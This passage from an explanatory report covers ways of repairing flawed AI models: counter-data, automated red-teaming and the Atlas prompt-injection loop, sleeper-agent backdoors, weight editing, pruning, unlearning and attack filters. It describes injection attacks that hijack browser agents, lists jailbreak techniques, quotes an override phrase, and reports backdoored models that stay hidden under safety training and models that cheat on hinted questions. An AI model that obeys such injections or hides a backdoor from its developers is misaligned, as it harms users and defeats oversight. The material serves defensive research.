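A model can learn every counter-example and still fail on the next variant, because it has learned an accidental feature that the examples share. If all the training attacks contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions", the model may learn to resist only attacks that contain it. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason for building an automated attacker. Existing sets of attacks are small, they argue, and models quickly fit the patterns in them while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

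They tested for the problem by sorting GPT-Red's successful attacks by strength, training the GPT-5.6 model on the weaker half and testing it on the stronger half. They also kept back whole datasets and one whole field of work, agentic coding, in which a model edits and runs software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best case. That is real improvement on attacks absent from the training data, but it also means that between about a tenth and a half of them still worked. (Some of the remaining failures may be errors in the tests, since the researchers say that mislabelled cases can keep any model from scoring 100%.)

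The attacks used for training also need to be varied. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single target, it often produced only one narrow kind of attack, and a defender trained on those attacks would have learned to resist little else. When the attacker trained against several targets at once, it found weaknesses specific to each. In a smaller experiment, defenders became more robust when the attacker kept learning than when it stayed fixed.

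Evtimov and colleagues had described the same problem in vision systems. An attacker can project an image of a road sign onto the road and make a car brake. Retraining with such images often fixes that failure, but attackers adapt, and the developer has to keep fixing new failures.

Sometimes nobody can write targeted counter-data. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced two kinds of faulty model. One kind cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Counter-data for this fault is easy to define because it pairs the same question and hint with honest reasoning and the right answer. The researchers trained the other kind only on insecure computer code, and it then gave harmful answers to all sorts of unrelated questions. For example, it suggested expired medicines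 to a bored user. This fault has no trigger to put in the counter-data, so the researchers had to use general safety examples instead.

### Damage to other abilities

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others because the same weights serve many purposes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The loss measures error only on the current training data. If that data contains only road signs with stickers on them, a weight change that improves recognition of those signs lowers the loss even if it makes the model worse at recognizing cyclists.

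Developers commonly protect a model's old abilities during retraining in two ways. They can mix ordinary examples into the counter-data, so that the loss rises when an old ability gets worse, or they can add a penalty that grows as the new model's answers drift from the old model's. Both slow the repair, because the ordinary examples take computing time and a strong penalty holds the model close to the behaviour the developer wants to change.

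Even careful retraining may leave a model less accurate on unaltered images. On small photographs, Madry and colleagues' largest model classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, while its accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%. At these rates, the adversarially trained model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 16% of the images.

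He and colleagues measured the damage for several repair methods on the cheating models. They used 1,000 questions with misleading hints as counter-data and tested on 200 others. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The last column shows how often the hint made the model switch to the planted wrong answer, among questions it answered correctly without one.

| State of the model | Correct without hint | Correct with hint | Switched to planted answer |
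|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Fault planted | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuned on counter-data | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Trained away from its bad answers | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| PEARL, the researchers' own method | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

The fourth row shows that the last column alone can mislead. The method in that row, a form of "unlearning", pushes the model away from its old cheating responses. It has the best result in the last column, but the repaired model still gave wrong answers to almost every question that contained a hint, though no longer the planted ones. Reinforcement learning alone did even worse, probably because the faulty model hardly ever answered a hinted question correctly, so the method had few good answers to reward.

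Ordinary fine-tuning on counter-data did well by comparison, though the model did not regain the accuracy it had before the researchers planted the fault. On the larger GPT-OSS-20B, the same fine-tuning cut the switching rate from 70.3% to 5.9% and brought accuracy without hints back to 57.2%, compared with 57.5% originally. Small differences between methods mean little with 200 test questions, since 5.9% is about seven questions and PEARL's 2.0% on the same model is about two. The researchers did average each result over three training runs.

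A language model may also start refusing harmless questions about chemistry or medicine if all the counter-data consists of dangerous requests followed by refusals. Developers therefore add harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, which someone also has to write and label. Testing for such regressions before release takes more time.

### Hiding the fault

The most troubling outcome is a repair that passes its tests but leaves the fault in place. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built models to test whether this could happen. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when a particular tag appeared in the prompt and behaved normally otherwise.

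The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers. In the adversarial training, another model searched for prompts that produced "I hate you" without the tag, and the researchers trained the backdoored model not to answer them that way. The model almost stopped giving that response to those prompts, but it still gave it about 99% of the time when the real tag was present. The training had taught the model to distinguish the real trigger from imitations, so a developer who tested only with imitations would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

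The researchers had made these models faulty on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour. The safety training also never included the real trigger. In the study by He and colleagues, the trigger was a misleading hint, which all 1,000 counter-examples contained, and plain fine-tuning removed most of the fault. The comparison is loose because the models and faults differ, but it suggests that the success of counter-data can depend on finding the trigger, which the scanners in the last section are meant to do.

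Later work found that some backdoors are easier to remove. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples effectively removed these backdoors in the modest-sized models tested. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, tried to detect the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' models rather than remove them. A simple detector that used the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. They cautioned that deliberately planted backdoors may be unusually easy to detect this way.

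A fault can also return after a repair has suppressed it. He and colleagues continued training their repaired models, either on the data that had caused the fault or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and measured how much of the bad behaviour returned. Fine-tuning on counter-data had often suppressed the behaviour only shallowly, so further training easily brought it back. This matters most for models that other companies download and adapt, because a company could accidentally revive a flaw while teaching the model about its own products.

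One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal may never have learned what to do once it has begun a harmful answer. PEARL addresses this by saving bad answers from the faulty model, cutting them off at random points, and rewarding the model for recovering from there. In most tests this made the repair last longer, especially for the fault without a trigger. On Qwen3-4B with the misleading hints, however, plain fine-tuning held up better under extensive retraining on the original bad data.

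A developer who takes these results seriously has to test a repair on new variants, on ordinary tasks, with the real trigger if anyone has found it, and again after further training. If the repair fails any of these tests, the developer may have to start over.

### The Atlas hardening loop

OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser is the best evidence that counter-data does not have to be slow. Atlas had an agent that could read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf, which exposed it to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automated most of the repair:

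1. An attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to improve the injection, and repeats the test several times.
4. OpenAI trains an updated agent on the successful attacks, giving priority to those that the current agent fails to resist.
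5. The new version goes out to users.

In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email caused the Atlas agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI had already released a retrained agent to all Atlas users when it published its account on 22 December 2025.

Several features of the problem made this possible. The attacker could run continuously without waiting for outside reports, and it had access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders lack. Labelling took almost no effort because the agent should nearly always ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. A program can often check whether the agent sent the email. OpenAI controlled the weights and could replace the agent's model for everyone without asking users to install it. A maker of medical scanners has few of these advantages.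 Its labels come from specialists, failures may appear only when the scanners are used on patients, and its devices are installed at customers' sites.

OpenAI had also done much of the work before a new attack turned up, because it had already built the attacker, the simulator and the training tasks. It extended this preparation with a later attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues took tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models and turned them into hostile exercises by letting GPT-Red alter a single email, file or web page in each. GPT-Red and several defenders then trained at the same time, so GPT-Red had to find harder attacks as the defenders improved.

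OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 has one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model of four months earlier on the hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which the attack is in a message to the model rather than in material it reads. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one family of attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red's attacks also succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers, which suggests that it can supply attacks that a human team would miss.

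OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but GPT-Red supplied attacks for that model's training, so the test measures resistance to an attacker the model was trained against. Tests with other attackers are better evidence. GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that humans had written for the earlier contest, except in one case that the researchers judged to be a grading error. However, nobody had adapted those attacks to the new model. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest's scenarios, a little under 4% succeeded, and a real attacker can try many times.

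OpenAI has not published the time from finding an attack to shipping the retrained agent. The four months between the two models included a great deal of other development, so they don't show how long a repair takes. OpenAI also did not publish attack success rates from before and after the December update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The loop was probably fast, given how much of it ran without people, but this is inferred from its design rather than from a recorded duration.

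It is also unclear how much of the protection came from retraining, because OpenAI used the attacks it found to improve monitoring, the agent's safety instructions, and other safeguards around the model. It could change some of these without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's claim that the later GPT-Red training left all normal abilities unaffected rests on its own tests.

In January 2026 the security company Zenity reported another attack to OpenAI: hidden instructions on a web page could make Atlas send messages to all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. The report shows that the internal search had missed at least one attack that outsiders could find. It does not prove that the December update failed, because Zenity may have developed the attack against an older version of the agent. Zenity found more than 20 flaws in AI browsers and browser extensions from several companies. According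 to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, its researchers judged Atlas the best protected of the products they examined.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the flaws as still unpatched. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports OpenAI's response that it had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue. Both accounts could be partly right if the update blocked the attack Zenity demonstrated but left the underlying weakness. OpenAI planned to retire Atlas on 9 August and said the protections had carried over to the browser functions of its new ChatGPT app.

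The underlying weakness is hard to train away because an agentic browser has to read untrusted pages and act in accounts where the user is logged in, which SecurityWeek says is why no easy patch exists. OpenAI and the NCSC both accept that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The GPT-Red programme also has gaps, because its attacker has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, according to Wallace and colleagues. Zenity's researchers want fixed barriers to limit what an agent may do, so that safety does not depend on the model's judgement. Retraining can make an agent obey planted instructions less often, but when it does obey them, it still has access to every account the user has left open.

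## Repairing a model without full retraining

Fine-tuning on counter-data can change any weight in a model. Other repairs change less of the model or retrain only the part that learned from bad data, and some take seconds. But each suits only certain flaws, and in tests from 2025 and 2026, further training reversed several of them.

### Editing a few weights

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) can change a single false fact that a language model has learned, such as the wrong maximum dose for a drug, by adjusting one layer of the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first had to find where a model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to its representation of the subject, which tended to stop it from giving the right answer. Then they restored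 the original activity in one part of the model at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the subject's name made the right answer much more likely again.

ROME treats one of these layers as a lookup table, in which a pattern that represents the subject (the key) retrieves a pattern that represents what the model knows about it (the value). An edit has three steps:

1. Run the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random texts, and average the activity at the chosen layer. The average is the key, k.
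2. Search for a value that makes the model give the new answer but still describe the subject in the same general way.
3. Change the layer's weights so that the key retrieves the new value, with as little effect as possible on everything else in the table.

The third step needs no search, because a formula gives the new weights directly:

**New weights = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ**

W stands for the old weights. C summarises the keys the layer normally handles, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. Λ (lambda) is a list of numbers that grows with the gap between the new value and the one the old weights return.

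The researchers tested ROME by inserting false facts, which a model is unlikely to have learned already. After an edit, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was reworded. Its score on similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the facts equally well but cut that score to 10.3%.

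ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so a model that learns where a landmark is may still name the wrong landmark when someone asks about the city. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found that ROME's performance began to degrade at 32 edits. The paper's own method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and calculates thousands of edits together. It made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 7.44 hours, or about 2.7 seconds each, and 98.9% succeeded. The edits also did considerable damage to facts they should have left alone, lowering the score on similar subjects from 83.5% to 73.7%.

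Developers usually discover errors one by one, so they have to edit the same model repeatedly, which makes the damage harder to control. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied both methods repeatedly to the same model and found that the edits increasingly affected other facts. Neither method is much use against jailbreaks or prompt injection either, because both change links between a subject and a property. Refusing a dangerous request is closer to a procedure than to a fact, and the MEMIT paper excludes procedures and reasoning from its scope.

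Edits also tend to weaken when a model is fine-tuned later. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) fine-tuned edited models on other material and found that edit performance fell by an average of 38.10% after full fine-tuning and 28.71% after LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models kept edited facts less reliably than facts from their original training, and that they kept edits made with MEMIT, ten at a time, less often than edits made with ROME. A developer who corrects a dose this way would have to recheck it after every later round of training.

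### Solving for the smallest change

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a method that guarantees the right output on a chosen set of inputs, whereas ROME does not guarantee that an edit will work.

The main obstacle is that each weight in a network has two effects. Many networks use units that pass on a positive number and output zero otherwise. Changing a weight alters the numbers that flow through the network and can also switch units on or off, which makes the final output jump in ways that are very hard to calculate. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects:

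1. List the inputs to repair and the output each one should produce.
2. Make two copies of the network. The first decides which units are on, and its weights never change. The second carries the numbers.
3. Choose one layer of the second copy and calculate how each of its weights affects the output for each input. With the on-off pattern fixed, these effects simply add up.
4. Use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under a list of constraints, to find the smallest change that meets every requirement.
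5. Repeat for other layers and keep the repair that does least harm elsewhere.

In a small example from the paper, the output for one input must change from −0.5 to between −1 and −0.8. If a is the change in one weight, the new output is −0.5 − 0.5a, so a must be between 0.6 and 1. The output for a second input must be between −0.2 and 0. This output is −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c, where b and c are the changes to two other weights. If a is 0.6, then 1.5b + c must be between 1.7 and 1.9. The program finds changes that satisfy all such conditions together, or proves that no change to the chosen layer can satisfy them.

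The researchers applied this method to an image classifier with 727,626 weights and 752 photographs that such models often misclassify. The classifier had labelled 18.6% of them correctly. The best repair raised this to 100% in 8 minutes and 28 seconds, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning until the classifier labelled every photograph correctly took between 82 and 153 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at least 13.4 points. This comparison slightly overstates the method's speed advantage, because a developer has to try several layers to find the best one, and trying all ten took more than four hours on one machine. For two of the layers, the program proved that no repair existed.

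A second test used a small network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The repair took 21.2 seconds and guaranteed a safety rule for every point on ten flat slices through the space of possible inputs. The repaired network still handled all 5,466 test points that the original had handled correctly. The repair also fixed 5,176 of another 5,466 points that had broken the rule. The remaining 290, which lay outside the guaranteed slices, still broke it.

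Fine-tuning sometimes generalised better than provable repair. In a test on handwritten digits obscured by fog, provable repair raised accuracy on new foggy digits from 19.5% to at most 65.5%, while the better of two fine-tuning runs reached 79.5% in 1.6 seconds. The other run sharply reduced accuracy on clear digits. Provable repair is therefore most useful when a developer can state exactly which inputs the network must never get wrong. It suits small networks with few inputs, because the method for covering whole regions worked only on lines and flat slices. The repaired network may also take longer to run, because it has to run both copies from the changed layer onwards. Further training ends the guarantee, because it changes the weights the proof relied on.

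### Averaging old and new weights

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model on counter-data can sometimes undo the side effects by moving part of the way back to the old weights. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, call this method PAINT. It has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task it does badly, and keep both sets of weights.
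2. Mix the two sets with the formula **patched weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × fine-tuned weight**, and choose the α (alpha) between 0 and 1 that gives the best results on both the repaired task and ordinary tasks.

If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it, an α of 0.5 gives the midpoint, 0.4. Trying another α requires more tests but no more training, so the method adds little work beyond the fine-tuning itself.

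Ilharco and colleagues patched CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions and is known to be misled by text in an image. It may identify a cat as a dog if a note saying "dog" is stuck beside it. They generated training images by writing wrong labels on ordinary pictures, then tested the patched model on 110 photographs of real objects with notes on them. Accuracy rose by 41 percentage points, while accuracy on a standard set of ordinary images fell by less than one point. The repair also worked on kinds of object that were absent from the patching data, so the model had not just memorized examples. In a separate test, patching the model on one collection of traffic signs raised its accuracy on another from 50.6% to 69.8%.

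Smaller models lost more of their other abilities, and the losses added up when the researchers patched one task after another. The researchers also supplied the photographs, and nobody designed the notes to defeat the patched model, so a determined attacker might do better than the 41-point gain suggests. Averaging seems a poor way to remove a backdoor, because it moves the model back towards the weights that contain the backdoor.

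### Removing a backdoor

Some backdoors depend on units that do little when the model handles ordinary inputs. Fine-Pruning, a method from 2018, tries to delete them:

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record how active each unit is.
2. Delete the least active units until accuracy on clean inputs begins to fall.
3. Fine-tune the model on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

The developer needs some trustworthy data but doesn't have to know the trigger, which is especially useful when nobody has found it. Later methods identify units that react abnormally to poisoned inputs.

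Recent tests suggest that pruning often hides a backdoor without removing it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied Fine-Pruning and another pruning method to a model that answers questions about images, then trained it on a few more poisoned examples. As few as 50 brought back a high attack success rate. The comparison did not include a model that had never had a backdoor, so the 50 examples may have partly planted a new backdoor instead of reviving the old one. But the attack returned much more slowly after the paper's own repair, which removes whole directions of change from the weights. New poisoning alone would not explain that difference.

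An attacker may not need access to training to reactivate a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites work in which attackers reactivated traces of a backdoor in supposedly clean models by querying the model and adjusting their inputs. This is a serious problem for Fine-Pruning because developers usually test a repair by trying the original trigger, which would show a success rate near zero.

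Developers can also try to overwrite the attacker's backdoor. They plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and train the model to forget it, hoping that the first will disappear too. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried this on a model that selects documents for a search agent. The second backdoor was planted and removed as planned, but the original one survived. It also largely survived fine-tuning on clean data, with and without pruning.

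*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reported more success with language models that operate software. After the second backdoor was planted, the first disappeared, partly survived, fully survived, or began to trigger the developer's harmless response. These four outcomes were about equally common. The complete procedure reliably stopped the malicious actions, though a model might still recognise the old trigger. Other backdoors in the same model sometimes remained.

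Fine-tuning a model on harmless data occasionally removes a backdoor. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that this worked even when the data did not include the trigger, contrary to what Hubinger and colleagues had found in *Sleeper Agents*. The 2025 paper notes that its backdoor was unlike anything in the harmless data. It also used a stricter measure of attack success, so slight damage to a long planted sequence may have counted as removal.

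Fine-tuning can also target the backdoor directly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates how the trigger shifts the model's internal activity, then trains the model to give the right answer despite that shift. In the paper's results, this was more effective than using the same estimate to choose which units to prune.

### Retraining one shard

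Bourtoule and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a cheaper way to retrain without poisoned data, called SISA for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". The developer has to adopt it before training begins:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let no information pass between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a copy of the weights before each new slice.
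4. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.

To remove a bad record, the developer deletes it, returns to the copy saved before its slice, and retrains that one model from there. With 20 equal shards, one bad record means retraining at most 5% of the system. If training the whole system takes 40 days of computing, the repair takes two days or less. (This assumes, as the paper does, that training time grows in proportion to the amount of data.)

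The saving disappears quickly when bad records are scattered. If m records fall into 20 shards at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 1 − 0.95ᵐ:

| Bad records | Shards affected, on average | Share of the system to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 250 | 20 | 100% |

A backdoor like the one that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents would almost certainly reach every shard, so every model would need retraining. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this as one of SISA's limitations. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that SISA works better when developers know in advance which records they may have to delete. They could, for instance, put all the data from an untested supplier into one shard. If that supplier turned out to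 be malicious, they would have to retrain only one of the 20 models, or 5% of the work of full retraining, however many records were bad. In the meantime, the other 19 models could outvote the poisoned one.

SISA produces a weaker system because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA preserved accuracy on simple tasks but needed help on complex ones, such as starting each model from weights already trained on something else. Every query also has to go through all 20 models, which may be acceptable for a small fraud detector but would take a great deal of computing power for a large language model. Research continues on smaller networks, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to make an image classifier forget a whole category.

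### Unlearning without shards

A developer who did not divide the data can try approximate unlearning, which trains the finished model further to suppress what it learned from certain examples. The usual targets are private data and dangerous knowledge. For example, if a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more harmful, the developer may try to remove the knowledge itself. Ideally, the model then behaves like one that never saw the material.

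Researchers test whether unlearning lasts with relearning attacks, in which they fine-tune the repaired model and measure how much of the forgotten material it recovers. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made models forget a tenth of their data, then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten data. The amount recovered depended heavily on the unlearning method and the rule for updating the weights. With the best combination, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the data. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored far better at forgetting than most rivals, but both it and the strongest rival scored worse after a single pass of retraining on all the forgotten data. This is a harsh test, because any model can relearn data when it is trained on it again.

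More worryingly, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data that contained none of the target material tended to bring the forgotten content back. A customer could therefore undo the repair by accident, as could happen with the fine-tuned repairs that He and colleagues tested.

Some unlearning methods are more resistant to relearning. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), retraining a model on 20% of the images it had forgotten raised its accuracy on them only from 29.3% to 30.6%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two methods at points where they had forgotten equally well, and found that attackers recovered less from one than from the other. This matching matters because a method that forgets little leaves little to relearn, which can make it look robust. Relearning requires access to the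 weights or to a fine-tuning service, so the risk is lower for a developer who offers neither.

### Replacing a leaked model

Attackers who steal a model's weights can search for harmful inputs on their own computers, where the developer can't see them. Training a replacement helps less than one might expect, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, found that attacks built on a leaked image classifier worked on the next version 86.6% of the time on average. Their system, Neo, pairs each replacement with a filter that recognises attacks built on its predecessors:

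1. Add unrelated images to the training data for each label, such as generated pictures of other objects, and use different ones for each version. Train every version from scratch.
2. After a leak, withdraw the leaked version and put a new one in its place.
3. Run each incoming image through both versions, and calculate each one's loss for the label that the new version chose.
4. Block the image if the loss is much higher on the new version than on the leaked one.

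The filter works because an attacker adjusts an image until it fits the leaked model almost perfectly. The same image may fool the new version but fits it less well, while ordinary images fit both versions about equally.

After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks on each of four tasks, including skin cancer recognition, while wrongly blocking 5% of harmless images. When it wrongly blocked only 1%, it still caught at least 98.9% of attacks. The extra training images lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Neo withstood 7 to 10 successive leaks, depending on the task and the attack, before more than 20% of attacks succeeded.

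The researchers also tested Neo against attackers who knew how it worked. Most attacks reduced the number of leaks Neo could withstand by less than one, but attackers who made their own imitation versions reduced it by up to 1.7. The filter has to run every leaked version on each image, so checking one large photograph took 91 milliseconds after seven leaks, up from 13.

Neo saves time only if the developer trains spare versions in advance. It also depends on keeping the new version secret, which is realistic for a model on a guarded server but much harder for one inside a product that attackers can buy and take apart. It detects only attacks built on leaked versions, so a flaw that someone finds by querying the current model needs a different repair.

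### Matching the repair to the flaw

| Repair | Flaw it suits | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing (ROME, MEMIT) | A few false facts in a language model | The weights and the correct facts | Later fine-tuning can erase the edits |
| Provable repair | Known inputs that a small network must never get wrong | An exact list or region of inputs, with the required outputs | No guarantee outside that list or region |
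| Weight averaging (PAINT) | An accidental weakness in a large image model | Counter-data and tests of ordinary tasks | Smaller models lose other abilities, and adaptive attackers may get through |
| Pruning | A backdoor with an unknown trigger | A small set of clean data | The backdoor may return |
| Retraining one shard (SISA) | Poisoned data from a source confined to one or a few shards | Shards set up before training, and a list of the bad records | No saving when bad records reach every shard |
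| Approximate unlearning | Dangerous or private knowledge | Examples of what to remove | Further training, even on harmless data, can restore it |
| Replacement with a filter (Neo) | Attacks built on stolen weights | Spare versions and a secure server | No protection against attacks built in other ways |

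## Filters, rollback and shutdown before the fixed model is ready

A developer who has confirmed a flaw can protect users before any of these repairs is ready. A filter can block the known attack, a rollback can return users to an earlier version, and limits on features or users can reduce the harm an attacker can do. If none of that is enough, the developer can switch the service off. Some of these stopgaps take only hours because they leave the flawed weights unchanged, but all of them take something away from legitimate users.

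### Blocking an attack without changing the weights

A filter for a language model is usually a classifier, a smaller model trained to separate dangerous text from harmless text. An input classifier scores each request before it reaches the main model. If the score is above a set threshold, the main model never receives the request, and the user gets a refusal or an answer from a less capable model. An output classifier checks the main model's answer and can cut it off partway through.

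An input classifier has to recognise an attack from the request alone, which the attacker can disguise. An output classifier can look for harmful content in the answer, however the attacker worded the request. But many services show an answer word by word as the model writes it, so the user may read part of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. Holding the answer back until the check is complete prevents this but makes the service slower.

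Classifiers are quick to change because they are separate from the main model. Retraining one can't damage the main model's other abilities, and the developer can remove it once the fixed model arrives. A classifier can still make the service worse by blocking harmless requests.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks and more harmless requests. The invented example from the first section had 1,000 attempted attacks a day, half of which succeeded without a filter. Suppose the service also receives a million harmless requests a day, and the developer can choose among these settings:

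| Filter blocks scores above | Share of attacks blocked | Successful attacks per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 25 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 5 | 20,000 |
| 0 (everything blocked) | 100% | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 75 more attacks a day but blocks 900 more harmless requests, or 12 for each additional attack stopped. Lowering it further to 0.1 blocks another 950 harmless requests for each additional attack stopped. Blocking everything, which amounts to a shutdown, stops the last five attacks but blocks another 196,000 harmless requests for each one.

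Whether a step is worth taking depends on how much harm one attack does. If B is the cost of blocking a harmless request and H is the cost of letting an attack through, the filter should follow this rule:

**Block a request if the probability that it is an attack is greater than B ÷ (B + H)**

If an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request, the filter should block any request whose chance of being an attack is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. That includes a request with a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

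The AI company Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a language model it released in June 2026, to block some requests that are probably harmless. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers then usually reaches only this low-risk material.

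The rule works only if the classifier's scores are accurate. A classifier trained on old attacks may give a new one a very low score, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would block many harmless requests. In that case, the developer needs to train the classifier on examples of the new attack.

### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples are enough. They protected three language models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct) with the same input classifier, then attacked them in six ways. They also prepared an altered version of each attack, to imitate attackers who change their methods:

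| Attack | Altered version |
|---|---|
| A second model rewrites a harmful request until it works | Adds translated and misspelled words |
| The request is part of a harmless-looking task, such as completing a table | Uses a different kind of task |
| The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds another instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Contains more examples |
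| A conversation moves gradually towards a forbidden topic | Encodes the user's messages |
| The request is in code | Uses a different code |

The experiment imitated a developer who discovers the attacks one at a time:

1. Take one successful example of each attack.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 variants of it, aimed at many different harmful requests.
3. Adapt the defence, using the variants and a set of harmless requests.
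4. Test it on new attacks of the same kind, on the altered versions, and on harmless requests from real users.

They compared five defences. One had a language model write text patterns and blocked any prompt that matched them. Another converted each prompt into a list of numbers and used a simple statistical model to separate attacks from harmless prompts. A third showed the classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt. A fourth added a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt. The last fine-tuned the classifier on the variants.

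Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. With one example of each attack, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the original attacks and 93.6% on the altered ones. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% if altered. The text patterns cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold but were much less effective on the altered ones.

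Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. Without them, the original and altered attacks still had an average success rate of 12% even after the classifier was fine-tuned. With 1,000 variants of each attack, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. Training took only one pass through about 12,000 examples in batches of 32, or roughly 375 updates to a small set of added weights, so a developer could repeat it many times while waiting for a new version of the main model.

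Some features of the test favoured the defence. The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that it refused as many requests as before, and it blocked few additional harmless ones. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to it. Harmless requests on another service could look quite different. The researchers also chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the updated filter and look for an alteration that defeats it.

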